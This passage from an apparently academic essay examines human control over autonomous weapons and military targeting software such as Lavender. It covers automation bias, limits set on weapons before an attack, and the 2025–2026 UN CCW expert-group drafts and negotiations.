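Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza, is a decision-support system, not a LAWS, because it does not carry out attacks. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male, even though the military knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

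The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats the 20-second approvals as a documented failure of oversight. But Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the early stories about decisions in seconds were probably incorrect, and that the results reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had chosen to accept.

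If the 20-second figure is right, the technology did not require analysts to work that fast. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the work would take about 6,200 hours, which forty analysts working eight-hour days could finish in under three weeks. The analysts were not responding to an incoming missile, so commanders could have assigned more people or attacked fewer targets. The case supports Schwarz's expectation that armies will prefer speed to control, but it does not show that they have to.

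American commanders present speed and human control as compatible. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) quote Admiral Brad Cooper, who said in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI can reduce work that took hours or days to seconds. They also report that the Maven system let 20 people do targeting work that had needed a team of 2,000 in 2003. If software does the collecting and sorting, the people who remain might have more time to think about each target, but they will have less if the army uses the time saved to attack more targets.

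A calculation with invented numbers shows why volume matters. Suppose that 10% of recommendations are wrong and that a reviewer catches either 30% or 80% of the errors:

| Recommendations | Wrong | Errors left if the reviewer catches 30% | Errors left if the reviewer catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 70 | 20 |

The better reviewer prevents five more errors in the first hundred. But if the software produces ten times as many recommendations, this reviewer lets through 20 errors, nearly three times as many as the worse reviewer did at the slower pace.

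More accurate software does not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If a better system made five errors in a hundred instead of ten, but the reviewer's catch rate fell from 80% to 30%, three or four errors would go uncaught instead of two.

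Shereshevsky worries about correct recommendations too. He imagines a human team that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike every target. Software could remove that practical restraint and allow far greater destruction without any unlawful strikes. His argument is theoretical, and it is still an open question whether armies without such software would destroy less.

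### Can an error rate measure moral agency?

A reviewer can catch most errors without making the moral decision that Schwarz wants people to make. They might catch 80% of them by comparing telephone numbers, for example, and never think about whether a strike is worth the deaths it will cause. A reviewer who thinks hard about those deaths comes closer to that decision, even if they approve the wrong target because an informant lied.

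Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied moral choices directly. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in command exercises with either a robot or a human adviser. They then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The adviser next recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and 30 cadets changed their choice. The proportion was almost the same with the robot (49%) as with the human (48%). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed again.

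Such quick changes could mean that the cadets deferred to whatever advice came last, or that they took seriously a consideration they had neglected, which is part of good moral reasoning. Their written explanations mentioned the number of deaths, duties to protect people, their own values and trust in the adviser. The percentages don't distinguish cadets who switched out of trust from those who switched after reconsidering the civilians' claims, although only the second group clearly made the decision their own.

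## Have the Geneva talks since 2018 found a form of control that meets her objections?

Schwarz's doubts apply most directly to a person who must judge a machine's output while an attack is under way. The main constructive answer since 2018 is that people can exercise much of their control earlier, when they decide what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. Delegates in Geneva wrote parts of this answer into their drafts, then removed some of those parts in September 2026.

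### Limits that people set before the attack

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, developed the idea for the ICRC and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The core problem, in their view, is that an autonomous weapon's surroundings trigger its attack. The person who activates it does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. They proposed three types of measures to reduce this uncertainty or compensate for it:

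- *Limits on the weapon* restrict its task, its types of target, its effects, and the area and time in which it operates. They also include ways to deactivate it.
- *Limits on the environment* keep the weapon away from civilians, or civilians away from the weapon.
- *Supervision* lets the user watch the weapon and intervene where necessary.

Under their legal test, users must have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects and be able to limit them as IHL requires. McFarland also placed control before the attack, but under this test it is not enough that people wrote the weapon's software.

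Israel's Harpy NG, a loitering munition, is a useful test case. It can circle over an area for up to nine hours, searching for enemy radars, and strike them without further human action. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini worry about this long search because the munition is poor at telling things apart and civilians may suddenly come into view.

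A commander could restrict a similar munition to one model of military radar, in four square kilometres of desert, for half an hour. Multiplying area by time gives two square-kilometre-hours, compared with 900 for a nine-hour search of 100 square kilometres. This measure is crude because it ignores how busy each place is, but the commander would have much less to foresee.

Restricting the munition to one radar model eases Schwarz's epistemic limit, because the commander can know which signal attracts it without following its calculations. It might still hit a radar with a civilian standing beside it, but the small area and short time reduce that risk, since recent reconnaissance can cover the whole area and has little time to go out of date. They also ease the temporal limit, because the commander can spend an hour deciding whether to launch, even if the munition later dives on its target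 within seconds. Keeping civilians out of the area would make a last-second intervention less necessary, but armies can rarely do that in enemy territory.

Supervision is less dependable. An operator with a video link and an abort button can prevent a mistake only if the link survives jamming and the operator has time to look. The operator may also trust the machine too readily, a tendency called automation bias, so supervision is still subject to the cognitive limit. The other measures do not remove this bias, but they make the attack depend less on anyone's alertness at the last moment. The bias could still affect the decision to launch if planning software had recommended the area.

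A munition under these restrictions is a good counterexample to the claim that people cannot control any autonomous weapon. It is weaker evidence against Schwarz's narrower claim about dynamic battlefields and attacks on people. A radar emits a known signal, while nothing comparable distinguishes a fighter from the man protecting his goats. Boulanin and colleagues thought that ethical concerns might require further constraints on weapons that target people. The restrictions also make the munition less useful militarily, because a radar can escape by moving outside the four square kilometres.

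### Who decides how much control is enough?

Amoroso and Tamburrini would not leave that decision to the commander, or even to the commander's government. In their view, people have three roles in the use of any weapon. They must act as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction does not lead to an unlawful attack. They must be in a position to answer for violations. And they must exercise moral agency, so that a machine does not make moral decisions about human lives.

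Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single level of control for all weapons, because a missile-defence system and a munition that searches for targets over a city present different risks. The required level varies with the weapon and its use, but people always keep all three roles. Since nobody can reliably predict how autonomous weapons will behave, their default is a high level of human control over selecting and attacking targets. States can make exceptions for specific weapons and uses, but only if they agree internationally that less control is enough for people to fill all three roles.

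Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, would be a plausible exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider it less problematic than the Harpy because it defends against objects. An army that wanted to use the restricted munition in the desert would also need other states to agree, no matter how carefully it drew the boundaries.

Their model reverses the effect of the Geneva consensus rule, because one state could block permission to use a weapon with less human control. This would protect against armies that loosen their own standards, but states that want these weapons would have little reason to accept the model.

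### From eleven principles to a draft instrument

The GGE moved more slowly. In 2019 it added an eleventh guiding principle, which said that human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law. Boulanin and colleagues recount that the group also concluded that the type and degree of this interaction needed "further clarification", so the delegates had agreed that people must be involved but had not settled what they must do.

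In 2023 states gave the group the more concrete task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired this work and kept revising a "rolling text" from 2024 onwards. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 states declared in September 2025 that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and over 70 supported this view a year later.

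The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, makes "context-appropriate human judgement and control" necessary for compliance with international law. It does not define the phrase, but it lists measures that states "should" take:

- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing legal obligations and "due regard for ethical considerations".
- Limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects.
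- Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention.
- Make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself.
- Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

Most of these are limits on the weapon and its environment, as Boulanin and colleagues had recommended. Other parts of the draft cover testing, training, understandable interfaces and ways to prevent automation bias.

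The munition in the desert would meet these conditions easily. A nine-hour search over a much larger area, even a whole province, might meet them too, because the draft sets no maximum duration or area. To exclude the worst cases, the draft would have to rely on its rule that people must be able to anticipate the effects, and states could disagree about how much anticipation is adequate.

### What the group adopted in September 2026

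The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Washington Post later reported that American and Russian diplomats had reworked the text during the last 15 hours of negotiations. They removed wording that required AI weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" way, according to Yu's summary, *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026). A summary by the Indian news agency IANS, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), adds that they forced out a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had selected. Neither requirement appears in those words in the December draft, so negotiators seem to have added them during 2026 and then removed them.

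Delegates discussed the result the following week, at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's next review conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, gives a fairly clear picture of what happened to several provisions:

| December 2025 draft | Adopted report, as delegates described it |
|---|---|
| Human judgement and control are necessary for compliance with the law | Kept, as "control and human judgment" |
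| People understand the weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances | Kept, according to the chair |
| States and individuals remain accountable | Kept, but France wanted more on how to do this in practice |
| The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention | Missing, according to France |
| States review significant modifications for compliance with IHL | Unresolved, according to France and the United States |
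| States ensure due regard for ethical considerations | Missing, according to Panama |

The rule on mission parameters seems to have disappeared very late, since a few hours before adoption Turkey was still explaining how it read a paragraph on the subject. The omission weakens the approach of setting limits in advance. If software can extend the munition's search from four square kilometres to forty, the commander's careful decision about the smaller area no longer controls the attack.

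In den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result". Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute", but still wanted to use the report as the basis for a treaty. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), also judged the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations, though one that did not reflect all the progress the group had made.

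### Does "human" apply to control?

A reader can take "human" to describe both nouns in the December phrase "human judgement and control", but it describes only "judgment" in "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) had strongly recommended linking "human" to both words.

The order matters because a machine can also exercise control. A timer that makes a munition destroy itself after half an hour controls the weapon, as does software that keeps it inside a boundary. Control in advance depends on such devices. But under the September wording, a state could argue that it had supplied the "control" by technical means and that a person needed to contribute only "judgment", perhaps well before the attack. The wording also suits the United States, which has long preferred "judgment".

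Delegates continued to describe the same paragraphs differently. France told the September meeting that the report reaffirmed human control over autonomous systems. Italy spoke of "human judgment and control" that people exercise "directly or indirectly". The United States praised the explanation of "control and human judgment".

Turkey gave a narrower reading before the adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, its representative said that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

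The point about constant control is easy to accept, since the munition in the desert is not under constant control either. Turkey's other point would leave the phrase with little force of its own, because any weapon that satisfied distinction, proportionality and precautions would automatically satisfy the requirement for control and human judgment. This is a plausible reading of a non-binding text that presents control and judgment as means of complying with the law. Even this reading sets a minimum requirement, because commanders cannot apply those three rules without some idea of what a weapon will do.

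### Two more years of talks

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on the 21st. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). They left the accord's legal status open.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter from Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, describes how the wording changed on the last night. Supporters of a binding protocol had offered "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" to win over Russia and the United States. At around two in the morning the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone.

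At the September meeting, Russia had said that human control was important for compliance with IHL, but that each state should choose the form of that control. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war causes. The United States asked for several more years of work on how existing IHL applies, with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. It did not reject an instrument at that meeting, although Løvold reports that it joined Russia in weakening the November mandate.

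Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a rulebook that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The ICRC also wants new law. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, it warned states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force", the phrase the drafts had replaced.

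Schwarz called the result a "damp squib outcome that threatens human control and human life", in a comment that Løvold quotes. She also thought it cast doubt on whether the negotiating framework was viable.

### Understanding, time and challenge

The drafts answer her epistemic objection best. Testing, training and limits on use can show a commander how a weapon is likely to behave, but only while the weapon stays much the same. At the rate Schwarz cited for drones, a system would receive between eight and 17 updates during the two-year mandate. A fixed boundary in the desert would still work after an update, but earlier tests of how well the software recognises radars might no longer be valid. The unresolved rule on reviewing modifications is therefore a serious gap.

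The December draft relies on limits to duration and on timely deactivation to address the problem of time. Its "and/or" wording lets a state use a self-destruct mechanism instead of a person who can stop the weapon. That may prevent an unwanted attack, but it doesn't give anyone more time to think. The limit on the number of engagements could slow the pace of killing if states chose a low number, but the draft sets no minimum period for deliberation before an attack.

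The draft addresses the cognitive problem less fully. Under it, states should prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", provide understandable interfaces and train their personnel. The experiments on operators suggest a more specific rule, that people should have evidence they can check independently of the machine's recommendation, but the draft does not include it.

Many of the cases that worry Schwarz also fall outside the talks. The adopted report characterises a LAWS as a combination of weapons and components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari notes that this could cover a loose network whose sensors and computers change roles during an operation. The definition therefore fits Schwarz's picture of a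 weapon as a network better than one limited to a single machine would. But it does not cover software that recommends a target when a person then sends a piloted aircraft to bomb it, because a human intervenes before the attack. These rules would therefore not protect against haste or undue deference by an analyst who approves such recommendations every 20 seconds.

### Does any provision require a moral decision?

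The December draft came closest to an explicit moral requirement with the phrase "due regard for ethical considerations." That wording would still have allowed a ministry to consider ethics when it bought the weapon and leave the commander to follow a checklist. Panama regretted that ethical considerations were missing, which suggests that the final report lacks even this requirement.

A supporter of the report could reply that "human judgment" already includes moral judgment. Article 36's point about proportionality supports this reply for attacks that endanger civilians. It offers less support in the case of an attack on soldiers in an empty desert, where proportionality may never arise. Schwarz would still want someone to make a moral decision about whether to kill them.

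The group drew a distinction close to Schwarz's between deciding to kill particular people and setting a policy for a class of them. Before the adoption, in den Bosch recorded that delegates understood the phrase "specific group of targets" in their definition to mean targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If those people choose only a category and the system picks targets within it, the weapon can still count as a LAWS. The delegates used the distinction to define which weapons they were discussing, but did not require a person to choose the particular targets.
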